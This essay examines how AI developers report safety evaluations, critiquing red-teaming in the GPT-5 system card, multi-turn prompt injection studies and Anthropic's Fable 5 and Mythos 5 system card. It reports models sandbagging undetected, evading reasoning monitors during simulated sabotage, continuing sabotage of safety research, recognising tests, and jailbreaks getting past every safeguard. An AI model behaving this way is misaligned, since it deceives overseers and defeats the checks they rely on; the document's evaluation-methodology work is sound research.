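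The original paper offers some advice on human uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with and without help from a model. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen, so they use a harmless substitute, which may be easier or harder to make. A study that lasts a few days may also miss what a novice could learn from a model over several months. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe such limitations, but haven't yet turned this advice into criteria that anyone can score.

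By late 2025, some developers were describing their methods in more detail. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, credits one system card, apparently Anthropic's, with describing how the company had elicited the model's abilities. The institute notes that the card also includes baselines and thresholds for ruling a capability in or out. Reed and colleagues had found gaps on these subjects, among others, but the institute didn't score the card against STREAM.

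Governments have also begun to write guidance. In January 2026, NIST invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public AI institutes, then built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). This document is mainly for outside evaluators, and it covers several of the same topics as STREAM, including the number of questions, the accuracy of automated graders and the reporting of uncertainty. It doesn't list STREAM among its references. It also leaves out the interpretation of results, so it can't replace STREAM's criteria on how a developer reached its conclusion.

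It does cover two subjects that are missing from STREAM's 28 criteria: contamination of the benchmark itself, and evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators report any case where a model mentions being in a test. The Network adds that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such remarks proves little. Any revision of STREAM should include both subjects.

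The network also warns evaluators not to improve their prompts on the questions they use for the final score. If they try 50 prompts on those questions and keep the best one, part of its success will be luck, and the score will be too high. STREAM requires developers to describe how they designed their prompts, but not to state whether they kept the final questions separate.

The network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for this tuning and keeping 20–30% for the reported result. On a 33-question benchmark, that would leave only seven to ten questions for the final score. Even with ten, a score of 50% would have an interval of plus or minus 31 percentage points. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of questions usually matters more, but 33 questions are too few for both purposes, however they are divided. A developer with such a small test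 could tune its prompts on similar questions from elsewhere, and should report doing so.

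## Red-teaming in the GPT-5 system card

STREAM doesn't cover red-teaming, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) illustrates which details readers need to judge a red-teaming effort. The card gives the results of most of OpenAI's red-team campaigns and some of the testers' backgrounds. It is much less clear about which safeguards were active when testers' attacks succeeded, and it doesn't report whether those attacks still worked after the fixes.

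### More than 5,000 hours

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a system of several models. A fast model answers most questions, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, answers the harder ones. OpenAI focused its red-teaming on the reasoning model. This makes sense when testing for weapons risks, where the model's ability matters most, but the results don't apply to the fast model. OpenAI also tested both models on a standard set of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On prompts about non-violent crime, the reasoning model gave unsafe answers 0.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% for the fast model.

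More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on the campaigns, or roughly 12 hours each.

| Campaign | Testers | Time or attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning violent attacks | 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security | Not stated | Testers rated GPT-5 safer than o3 65.1% of the time |
| Hidden instructions in ChatGPT's data sources | Two outside groups | Two weeks | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
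| Microsoft's red team | More than 70 Microsoft experts, plus automated tools | Several weeks, almost a million automated conversations | As safe as o3 or safer in most categories, with room to improve on users in distress |
| Bioweapons, side by side | People with PhDs or studying for them | Not stated | Testers rated GPT-5 safer than o3 60.0% of the time |
| Bioweapons, ten scoring rubrics | Not stated | Not stated | Similar scores, with o3 often disclosing slightly more |
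| Bioweapons, through the API | 19 people with biology PhDs | 10 days, about 380 hours | 46 potential jailbreaks, 3 of practical use |
| FAR.AI, a research group | Not stated | 80 hours in one week | One possible way past every safeguard, with much worse answers |
| Gray Swan, a red-teaming company | Users of its public platform, number not stated | 28,367 attempts | 277 successes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Institute staff with access to non-public details | Not stated | One jailbreak past every safeguard |

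The table accounts for only about 460 of the 5,000 hours. OpenAI doesn't break down the rest, so readers can't tell whether the violent-attack campaign took 50 hours or 2,000.

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) listed its red-teamers by name, which let readers look up their experience. The GPT-5 card has no such list. People who test models for weapons knowledge may have good reasons to stay anonymous, and for most purposes "19 people with biology PhDs" is more useful than a list of names.

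In the violent-attack campaign, testers prompted GPT-5 and o3 in parallel without knowing which was which, then judged which answers were safer. This design provides a baseline and prevents testers from favouring the new model. But a win rate only compares the two models, so GPT-5 could win by giving slightly less help than o3 even if both gave real help with an attack.

OpenAI calls this effect "large", citing a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, as 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. OpenAI compares GPT-5's 65.1% with o3's 34.9%, but these are shares of the same comparisons and must add up to 100%. Comparing GPT-5's 65.1% with the 50% expected from equally safe models gives an h of 0.31. The same correction reduces h for the side-by-side bioweapons result from OpenAI's 0.40 to 0.20.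 GPT-5 was probably safer than o3, but by a modest margin.

### Which safeguards, and which version

Someone who wants bioweapons instructions from GPT-5 has to overcome its training to refuse. They then have to get the answer past a monitor, a separate model that checks answers before users see them. An attack that gets past only the training is much less serious than one that gets past both, so readers need to know which safeguards were active during testing.

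In the API campaign, testers reached GPT-5 through the interface that other companies' software uses. They reported a potential jailbreak about once every eight hours, and found specific, practically useful information about once every 127 hours, three times in total. OpenAI writes that those three reports "would have been blocked" by the monitor, but also that a prototype of the monitoring system was on during all the bioweapons campaigns. Either the three answers got past the prototype, which would be a failure that OpenAI later fixed, or the prototype recorded answers without blocking them, which would not be a failure.

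The case for the monitor also depends on how often it misses dangerous content. OpenAI reused the monitor it had built for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. On a deliberately hard set of examples, it caught 83.8% of the dangerous content. That figure probably understates its everyday performance, because the set included cases that a previous version had missed.

OpenAI also reviewed 60 of Gray Swan's 277 successes, ten from each of six types. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two weren't real successes. This is good evidence, but the sample is small. Even in a random sample, finding no misses in 58 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about 5%, or around 14 of the 277.

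The most worrying result came from the UK AI Security Institute, whose testers could see the monitor's design and its reasoning. They found several jailbreaks that got past the model's refusals and one that got past every layer of protection. OpenAI was still patching that one when it published the card. OpenAI says that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually lost their account. That may be true, but readers would want to know how long the institute took to find the attack and how useful the model's answers were. CAISI, the institute's US government equivalent, also tested the safeguards, but the card doesn't report its results.

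OpenAI is fairly open that the fixes were unfinished. After the attacks through ChatGPT's data sources, it changed some safeguards before release and left other problems for later. It also planned to address some of FAR.AI's findings after release. OpenAI says it tested the complete system in the final product, but it doesn't say that anyone repeated the successful attacks on the repaired version.

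The GPT-5 system card also does not always make clear which version of the model the testers used. Microsoft worked with several checkpoints (versions saved during training), and the side-by-side bioweapons campaign used earlier checkpoints for a minority of its tests. A later version might be safer or less safe. OpenAI could easily have given dates, as it did for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, whose results are for the 13 July version.

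### How 2% becomes 87%

Gray Swan's testers elicited the harmful behaviour in 277 of 28,367 attempts, which OpenAI reports as an attack success rate of 0.98%. This rate is per attempt, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
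|---|---|---|
| 0.98% | 9% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |

Two developers with equally vulnerable models could therefore report attack success rates of 2% and 87%, if the first reported the share of single attempts that succeeded and the second reported the share of targets breached within 100 attempts.

Readers can't use the formula to convert one rate into the other, because real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose testers try 100 forbidden requests and succeed 2% of the time on average. Making 100 attempts at each request will succeed on about 87 of them if every request works 2% of the time, but on only two if those two always work and the other 98 never do. Attackers also learn from each other. Gray Swan's 277 successes fell into just six types, so many testers were probably reusing methods that already worked. To show which situation applies, a developer has to publish the success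 rate after several numbers of attempts.

The choice of grader affects the results as much as the attempt limit does. In the API campaign, testers reported 46 potential jailbreaks, but OpenAI judged that only three had practical value for a weapon. A strict grader and a lenient one could therefore differ by a factor of 15 on the same conversations. Results also depend on the prompts. On a set of hard bioweapons prompts written by specialists, gpt-5-thinking gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, eight times Gray Swan's rate. Both figures are valid, but Gray Swan's includes the clumsy attempts of everyone who took part.

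Cisco, which sells AI security products, ran a larger comparison in 2026. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives the success rates for single-message and multi-message attacks.

| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
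| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro looks much safer than Nova Micro when tested with single messages, but much less safe in conversations of several messages. The ranking of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also reverses, but that may be due to chance. Cisco ran 1,456 conversations across 15 models, or about 97 per model, so the 8.5-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 has a margin of error of about 11 points.

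Nova Micro's result is odd, since persistence shouldn't make an attacker less successful. Cisco probably used different prompts in the two tests. If so, the gaps in the table don't measure the effect of persistence alone.

Settings can affect safety as much as the choice of model. Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages from 88.3% to 43.5%. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's researchers found no public model card or benchmark that reported this kind of variation. A company that relies on the success rate for one setting but uses the model in another may be getting a far less safe model.

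### What Audit Cards would add

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose a list of the context that readers need for any evaluation, including red-teaming. They drew the list's six kinds of information from 25 earlier papers and also interviewed ten experts. They ask evaluators to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. A developer can put all this in its model report without publishing a separate document.

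To see what existing reports included, they scored 20 published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. They gave each kind of information a 0 if it was absent, 1 if minimal and 2 if comprehensive. The survey came out before GPT-5, so the last column below applies the survey's headings to the red-teaming in OpenAI's card.

| Information | Average score | GPT-5 card |
|---|---|---|
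| Who the evaluators are | 0.75 | Backgrounds for several campaigns |
| What they evaluate, and why | 1.25 | Clear topics, versions often unclear |
| How they do it | 1.15 | Good on comparisons, thin on what counts as success |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | Hours for some campaigns, safeguards unclear |
| Integrity, such as selection and pay | 0.15 | How OpenAI chose the API testers, but not what it paid them |
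| Review and communication | 1.10 | No independent review described |

Reports were worst at disclosing the circumstances that could bias a result. Thirteen of the 20 omitted access and resources entirely, and none covered them comprehensively. Only three disclosed anything about how the developer chose or paid the evaluators. Twelve gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background, such as their record of similar work.

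Microsoft's part in the GPT-5 tests shows why integrity deserves a heading. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors and sells access to its models, so it gains if customers believe GPT-5 is safe. It also has good reason to find problems before its customers do. The card gives Microsoft's favourable conclusion without mentioning the relationship. Most informed readers will know about it, but fewer would know who paid a smaller testing company.

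Staufer and colleagues scored only how thorough the reporting was. A report could earn full marks for explaining that nobody had reviewed the evaluation, much as a developer can under STREAM. The scale is also coarse. A report that mentions API access in passing could get the same score of 1 as a report that describes everything except the testers' time limit.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI claims that the model is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including over long sessions. It cites offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. The passage gives no jailbreak success rate, number of testers or hours of testing, so "significantly" could mean that the success rate fell from 2% to 1% or from 2% to 0.01%. The GPT-5 card was more informative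 on this point.

OpenAI has improved its approach to retesting, however. It now checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work on the new model, which software engineers call regression testing. It had done something similar for GPT-5 with its set of hard bioweapons prompts, on which unsafe answers fell from 17.1% for o3 to 7.9% for GPT-5. But testers develop jailbreaks against the models that exist at the time, so old jailbreaks tend to make a new model look safer than it is. OpenAI therefore also ran new rounds of automated red-teaming, in which AI systems search for attacks. For automated rounds, readers need the number of attempts and some measure of how capable the attacking system is, instead of the hours and qualifications of human testers.

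OpenAI relied heavily on automated attackers for GPT-5.6. In a post about preparing Astra for release, OpenAI describes using them to find universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and then extending its safeguards to cover more of these jailbreaks. For Astra, it put more effort into training the model itself to refuse.

The overview also covers red-teaming in which testers instruct the model to escape supervision. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out simulated sabotage while evading the monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI stresses that these findings came mostly from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that in broader tests Astra broke security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI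 deserves credit for publishing such an unfavourable result. The result also affects how much readers should rely on the company's other tests, since a model that can hide its abilities might do so without instructions, though OpenAI's results don't show that Astra does this.

### Refusal rates and single prompts

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published a paper on how safety evaluations can mislead. Many evaluations measure how often a model refuses harmful requests. Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test but would not help the people who needed it. Anthropic recommends measuring unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. OpenAI had taken a similar approach with GPT-5, which it trained to give the most helpful answer that stays within its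 safety rules.

Anthropic's other main criticism is of tests that use a single prompt. In its example, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems harmless, but the conversation as a whole reveals a plan for a romance scam. Anthropic wants developers to have one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

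This is a more realistic test, but the result depends on the length of the conversation. A model with an independent 2% chance of failing on each message would fail about 10% of five-message conversations and 33% of 20-message ones. Developers who follow Anthropic's advice should therefore report how long the conversations were. The simulated user will also write different messages to different models, so the test is less uniform than a fixed list of prompts.

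The paper warns that AI graders may pass an answer containing harmful information because it also includes a disclaimer. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic wants developers to check these graders against human experts, publish the statistical uncertainty and document the test settings. Much of this advice is already in STREAM. Anthropic had also complained in its 2023 post *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* that many evaluations were poor indicators of a model's abilities or safety. It is still useful for a leading developer to publish this advice, because readers can now hold its own reports to it.

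### Standard tests and open-ended probing

A standard set of prompts is the best way to compare models. The research institute Epoch AI argues that benchmarks are the only evaluations whose results readers can easily compare numerically across companies and over time. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Giving both companies' models the same test removes many of the differences that make published success rates hard to compare.

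But standard sets become less useful once models score almost perfectly on them, as OpenAI's recent models do on its older set of forbidden requests. OpenAI introduced a harder set with ChatGPT agent, and announced in the GPT-5 card that it would soon stop publishing results for the old one. A fixed set also can't contain attacks that nobody has thought of yet. On the set of known jailbreaks, gpt-5-thinking gave safe answers at least 99.5% of the time in every category, but the UK AI Security Institute still found a way past all its safeguards.

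Open-ended probing can find such failures, but a search that finds nothing is only as convincing as the testers' skill, time and access. FAR.AI spent 80 hours on GPT-5 without finding a complete jailbreak that gave high-quality answers. If OpenAI had hired only FAR.AI, its card would have looked much more reassuring, even though the jailbreak that the institute found would still have existed.

Developers can combine the methods by turning each red team's discoveries into a standard test for later models, as OpenAI does with its regression tests. But OpenAI also uses red-team data to improve its safeguards, and a model that does well on attacks it was trained to resist may do badly on slightly different ones. Developers can check for this by keeping some of the successful attacks out of training and reporting the results on those separately.

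## The Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, read by outsiders

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, but outsiders can rerun very few of the tests behind its most important safety conclusions. They can still use it to compare the model with earlier ones, look for inconsistencies and learn about many unfavourable results, some from independent testers.

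Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, which usually passes risky requests about biology or cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards.

### One sentence on filtering in 319 pages

Anthropic devotes 119 pages to alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 56 to capabilities, 42 to the severe risks covered by its safety policy and 34 to the model's own welfare. It devotes one sentence to training data filtering, no more than in its much shorter summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* also lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods as undisclosed. The number of pages is therefore a poor measure of how much a developer discloses.

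The system card's length is also a drawback. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the system cards of major new models, says in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that he skipped parts of this one. Most customers will probably read only the two-page summary at the front. For the first 16 days, that summary gave the alignment risk as "low", while the relevant section said "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary and recorded the change in a public changelog, which is good practice for such a long document.

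### The main conclusions

| Subject | Anthropic's conclusion | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Treats the model as able to help significantly | Expert red-teaming, automated tests |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Below the threshold, but near it | Expert exercises, two tests of biological prediction and design |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Staff experience, capability trends, unpublished productivity measures |
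| Cyberattacks | In the lower of two risk tiers, but in need of extra safeguards | Hacking tests, attacks on the safeguards |
| Misalignment | Risk "very low" | Simulated conversations, monitoring of internal use, outside tests |

The tests matter much more for some of these conclusions than for others. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 and 0.91 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In a test of evading DNA suppliers' screening, it produced workable designs for only two of ten pathogens. But Anthropic would have treated the model as able to help with known weapons unless it found compelling evidence that the model couldn't. A fault in these tests therefore gives readers little reason to doubt that decision.

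The evidence on Fable 5's cyber safeguards is mixed. In a public competition, testers made about 100,000 attempts against similar safeguards on Opus 4.8 and found only two jailbreaks, both for single tasks. But the UK AI Security Institute's testers got Fable 5 to answer individual questions about cyberattacks within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. The institute warned that its testing time was not a measure of the safeguards' strength. Anthropic calls the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break, which fits the competition's results better than the institute's.

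### Novel weapons: from an exercise to a judgment

Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covers models that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Its strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might cross this threshold came from a harmless exercise. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered fungus that attacks rice. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

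Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team used the model, so readers can't tell whether the specialists would have beaten the generalists without it. With only six teams, a random ranking would also put generalists in first and second place one time in five. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools, but nobody tested that estimate. Anthropic doesn't disclose the teams' scores, the grading instructions or the number of graders.

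Outsiders can learn much more about the two tests Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, models had to predict which of 1,000 modified virus shells would assemble correctly. Anthropic gives the time limits, hardware, number of attempts and scoring method. Dyno hasn't published its sequences, so outsiders can't rerun the test without the company's help. Mythos 5 had the highest median score, but every model since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had passed the mark Anthropic set for notable performance. Passing that mark therefore couldn't show whether Mythos 5 had crossed the more serious threshold.

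The evidence on the other side came mainly from experts who tried to use the model for harmful purposes. They found that it rarely produced original ideas and tended to continue with plans after identifying flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams planned catastrophic biological attacks, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Anthropic reasonably withholds the plans and the experts' full reports. The experts mostly used an earlier version of the model without its usual refusals. Anthropic expected the final version to have similar abilities but didn't compare the two directly.

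The last step is the hardest to check. Anthropic lists the evidence on both sides, adds that AI tends to do worse in real work than in tests, and concludes that the model falls short of the threshold. It calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models, but doesn't explain how it weighed the evidence or what result would have changed its conclusion. Reed and colleagues found the same gap in the 2025 reports. Two experts could read the 16 pages on chemical and biological risks and reasonably disagree. Anthropic limited the consequences of a mistake by blocking advanced biology requests in Fable 5.

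### Alignment: how Anthropic got to "very low"

Anthropic's largest alignment test is an automated audit. An AI investigator sets up each of about 1,450 scenarios and plays the users, and an AI judge scores the tested model's behavior. Anthropic used two investigators, for about 2,900 sessions per model.

| Evidence | Result | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Automated audit | Similar to Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview | The full list of scenarios, and the company's code and staff sessions used in some of them |
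| Petri, a public audit tool | Level with other recent Claude models, better than competitors | Very little, since the tool and its scenarios are public |
| UK AI Security Institute | Did not sabotage safety research unprompted, but continued sabotage in 14% of cases | The scenarios, and some data that came through non-public access |
| Monitoring of internal use | Got round restrictions in under 0.01% of responses | The conversations and the total number of responses |
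| Overall judgment | Risk "very low" | How Anthropic weighed the evidence |

The audit is useful for comparing models, but it can't show that misaligned behaviour is rare because, as Anthropic explains, the scores depend heavily on its choice of scenarios. Yet in its post announcing the models, Anthropic cited the audit to describe misaligned behaviour as "low", as well as similar to that of Opus 4.8.

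Both investigators and the judge were also Claude models, and one investigator was Mythos 5 itself. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI graders may favour models from their own family. The Petri comparison reduces this problem by averaging the scores of judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it has only 173 scenarios and simulates all the tools the model uses.

The monitoring result should include the total number of responses staff generated. If they had generated 100 million, 0.01% would be 10,000. Anthropic also discloses that it accidentally trained the model on feedback about its reasoning in "a small fraction" of training episodes because of technical errors, but it doesn't give the fraction. This matters because such training could teach a model to leave suspicious thoughts out of the reasoning that monitors read.

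Anthropic reached its overall judgment mostly by comparing the new model with Mythos Preview, whose risk it had assessed in an earlier report. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that key sections of that report remain redacted. An outsider who wants to check the "very low" judgment therefore has to rely on a second, incomplete document.

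As an unusual check of its own, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it whether the alignment section was a fair summary. The model answered favourably but added that Anthropic had limited some details for competitive reasons. Anthropic thought the answer was slightly more favourable than the model's accompanying list of possible concerns justified. It published the answer but not the list, which would have been more useful to readers.

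### What CAISS found

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared this card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its researchers, led by Michael Riegler, examined the documents but did not test the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test frameworks or private evaluation methods. Others need a large computing budget or a version of the model that isn't publicly available.

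A public benchmark may not be enough for outsiders to reproduce a developer's results. On ExploitBench, a test of software hacking, Anthropic used the benchmark's standard software and reports that Mythos 5 achieved 78% of the possible steps, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. When Anthropic ran the test on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. An outsider with access only to Fable 5 therefore could not reproduce the 78%, even with the same tasks and software.

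According to Simula, CAISS found similar problems in the other companies' cards and judged that Anthropic disclosed more about contamination and how its model compared with competitors' models. The comparison is useful, but it covers only a few documents and ranks disclosure, not safety.

CAISS's harshest criticism is about results that got worse. Simula reports that Mythos 5 is "about seven times more likely" than older versions to compromise safety research, and that Anthropic placed this and other regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The figure probably comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos 5 actively continued sabotage in 14% of cases, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview. The institute had written the first acts of sabotage into the record as if the model had already carried them out. Without those inserted acts, it found no sabotage by Mythos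 5. Simula's summary omits this condition, which makes the result sound much worse than it was.

The institute still considers the increase noteworthy, because a model that begins to misbehave in real use might be more likely to continue. It also found that Mythos 5, when asked, could tell a real record from an imitation 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model may therefore have behaved well in the other test partly because it recognised that it was a test.

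The complaint about the reassuring headline is only partly fair. Anthropic printed the institute's findings in detail, and its opening summary mentions the worse handling of conversations about suicide and self-harm. But the summary leaves out some of the most important bad news. It omits the 14% result, and on prompt injection (attacks hidden in material that the model reads) it highlights the model's best score.

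CAISS also objected to a hidden safeguard that made Fable 5 perform worse on certain requests for help with building advanced AI. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the card but did not notify users when it applied. The programmer Simon Willison notes that, after a public outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. It now passes such requests to an Opus model. The original version would also have been a serious problem for outside testers, who could have measured a low score without knowing that the safeguard had caused it.

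Users can also lose access entirely. Simula reported in its summary that a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide. Until access returned, ordinary users could not reproduce even a fully documented result.

### How to detect and disclose contamination

Simula describes a contamination disclosure as an admission that a developer accidentally trained a model on test material. A report should disclose at least that much, but readers also need to know how the developer searched for such material, because finding none means little if the search was cursory.

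The developer can start by searching the training data for questions and answers from the benchmark. It can look for long runs of identical words in text and compare images using a perceptual hash, a short code that stays almost the same when a picture is resized or compressed. *Benchmark Contamination*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic used such hashes but that some leakage was inevitable. A search for identical words, for example, can easily miss a paraphrase or a translation.

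A second method is to compare the model's answers with the official ones. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Anthropic had a Claude model compare each fix with the official solution and score it from 0 to 1 for signs of memorisation. This can produce false alarms, because some bugs have only one obvious fix. A developer can reduce these by writing new questions of the same difficulty and checking whether the model does worse on them, but good replacements aren't always possible.

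Models with tools can also find the answers during the test. CAISI, a US institute, used a language model to search its test records and found several cases in which the tested model had obtained the solution improperly. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of difficult expert questions, Anthropic blocks the model from opening websites that may contain the answers and publishes the blocklist in an appendix.

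Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and the developer finds 50 of them in the training data. The model gets 45 of those 50 right, and 270 of the other 450, so it scores 63% overall but 60% on the clean questions. If a rival model with no contamination scores 61% both overall and on the clean questions, removing the contaminated questions reverses the ranking. The developer should publish both scores, the number of questions it removed, and the rule it used to find them. The contaminated questions might also have been easier, so it would help to show how an older model, trained without them, scored on the contaminated and clean questions.

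CAISS praised Anthropic for disclosing more about contamination than its competitors, but Simula also reports that the company had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. Both can be true, because a company can disclose less than it used to and still disclose more than its competitors.

### Private tests and confidential reruns

Anthropic has good reasons to keep some tests private. Publishing its virology tasks could help someone work out how to acquire a pathogen, and publishing Dyno's sequences could contaminate the training data of later models. Some alignment tests include the company's own code and records of its employees' work. Anthropic also withholds most of its measures of how much AI speeds up its research, citing competition. These reasons apply much less to an outside body that agrees to keep the material confidential.

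| Type of evidence | Example | What an outside body could do |
|---|---|---|
| Public test and model | Petri on Fable 5 | Rerun it, although the safeguards may pass some conversations to Opus 4.8 |
| Public test, restricted model | ExploitBench on Mythos 5 | Rerun it if Anthropic provides access |
| Private test | Virology tasks, the alignment audit | Rerun it under confidentiality |
| Past events | Staff use of the model, the rice exercise | Inspect the records, but not repeat the events exactly |

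Outsiders already have much of what they need to rerun some of the private tests confidentially. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop the virology tasks, and Dyno grades the answers to its own design test. These organizations might need little more than access to the right version of the model and permission to publish the result.

One of Anthropic's mistakes shows why this would be worthwhile. A private test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic discovered that it had run the test on different types of processor, which affected the scores. When it repeated the test on a single type, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from 42 to 61 times, while that of Claude Opus 4.6 stayed at about 30. Mythos Preview's speed-up had been about 41% higher than Opus 4.6's, and was now almost twice as high. Anthropic had also published the wrong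 score for Claude Sonnet 4.6, giving 16.53 instead of 22.33.

Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these errors, but readers of the earlier cards had almost no way to discover the processor problem. An outside body that reran the test on its own computers might well have noticed it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest matching the strength of a claim to how much access outsiders have to the evidence for it. Their proposal is for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but it would also work for model reports. Claims that anyone can test would get full weight, and those that only a confidential reviewer can test would get qualified support. A developer could still mention evidence that no outsider may see, but could not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release.

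Under this rule, Anthropic would have to show a reviewer its private evidence for the conclusion about automated AI research or make a weaker claim. Anthropic relies mainly on its employees' experience, an index calculated from internal benchmark results, and productivity measures that are mostly unpublished. METR, a research group that tests AI models, found Mythos 5 roughly in line with the existing trend. But METR's tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and the group wanted more time and information.

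Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of AI help with weapons as an example of material that even a confidential reviewer may not be able to see. That seems too pessimistic, at least for tests like these, because outside companies already help write them.

### What changed in later cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the company disclosed incidents involving its models. This substantial change came less than three months after the June card and apparently resulted from real events, not from anyone rerunning that card's tests.

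Anthropic again released one model in two forms, with fewer safeguards on the Mythos version, so outsiders who can use only Fable 5.1 face much the same obstacles to reproduction as before.

The new card was shorter than the June one but still over 200 pages long, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. He also directs readers to a separate risk report that Anthropic published in August. Anyone checking the company's conclusions now has to read both documents and work out which evidence applies to which model.

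## Transparency scores and evaluation records across the industry

Checking Anthropic's conclusions about one model now means reading two long documents, and comparing a dozen developers this way would take weeks. Two research projects have tried to make such comparisons easier. The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company a score out of 100 for what it discloses. Evaluation Cards, a newer project, collects published test results in one database and marks the details missing from each. Both projects found that developers leave out a great deal, but the best-known figures from each project are easy to misread. For example, the Index's average score fell by 17 points in 2025, mostly because it covered a different set of companies.

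### How the Index awards points

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about disclosure, called indicators. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose model" in EU law.) Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company handles misuse. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company scores the same for publishing an organisation chart as for publishing the results of its risk tests.

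The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote reports answering all 100 questions about their flagship model. For six others, the researchers wrote the reports from public documents, with help from an AI agent. The remaining ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, received no score. Two researchers separately judged the 13 reports on each question and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions. The team then sent each company its provisional score and let it correct mistakes or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. The final scores therefore partly measure how much effort a company put into the Index.

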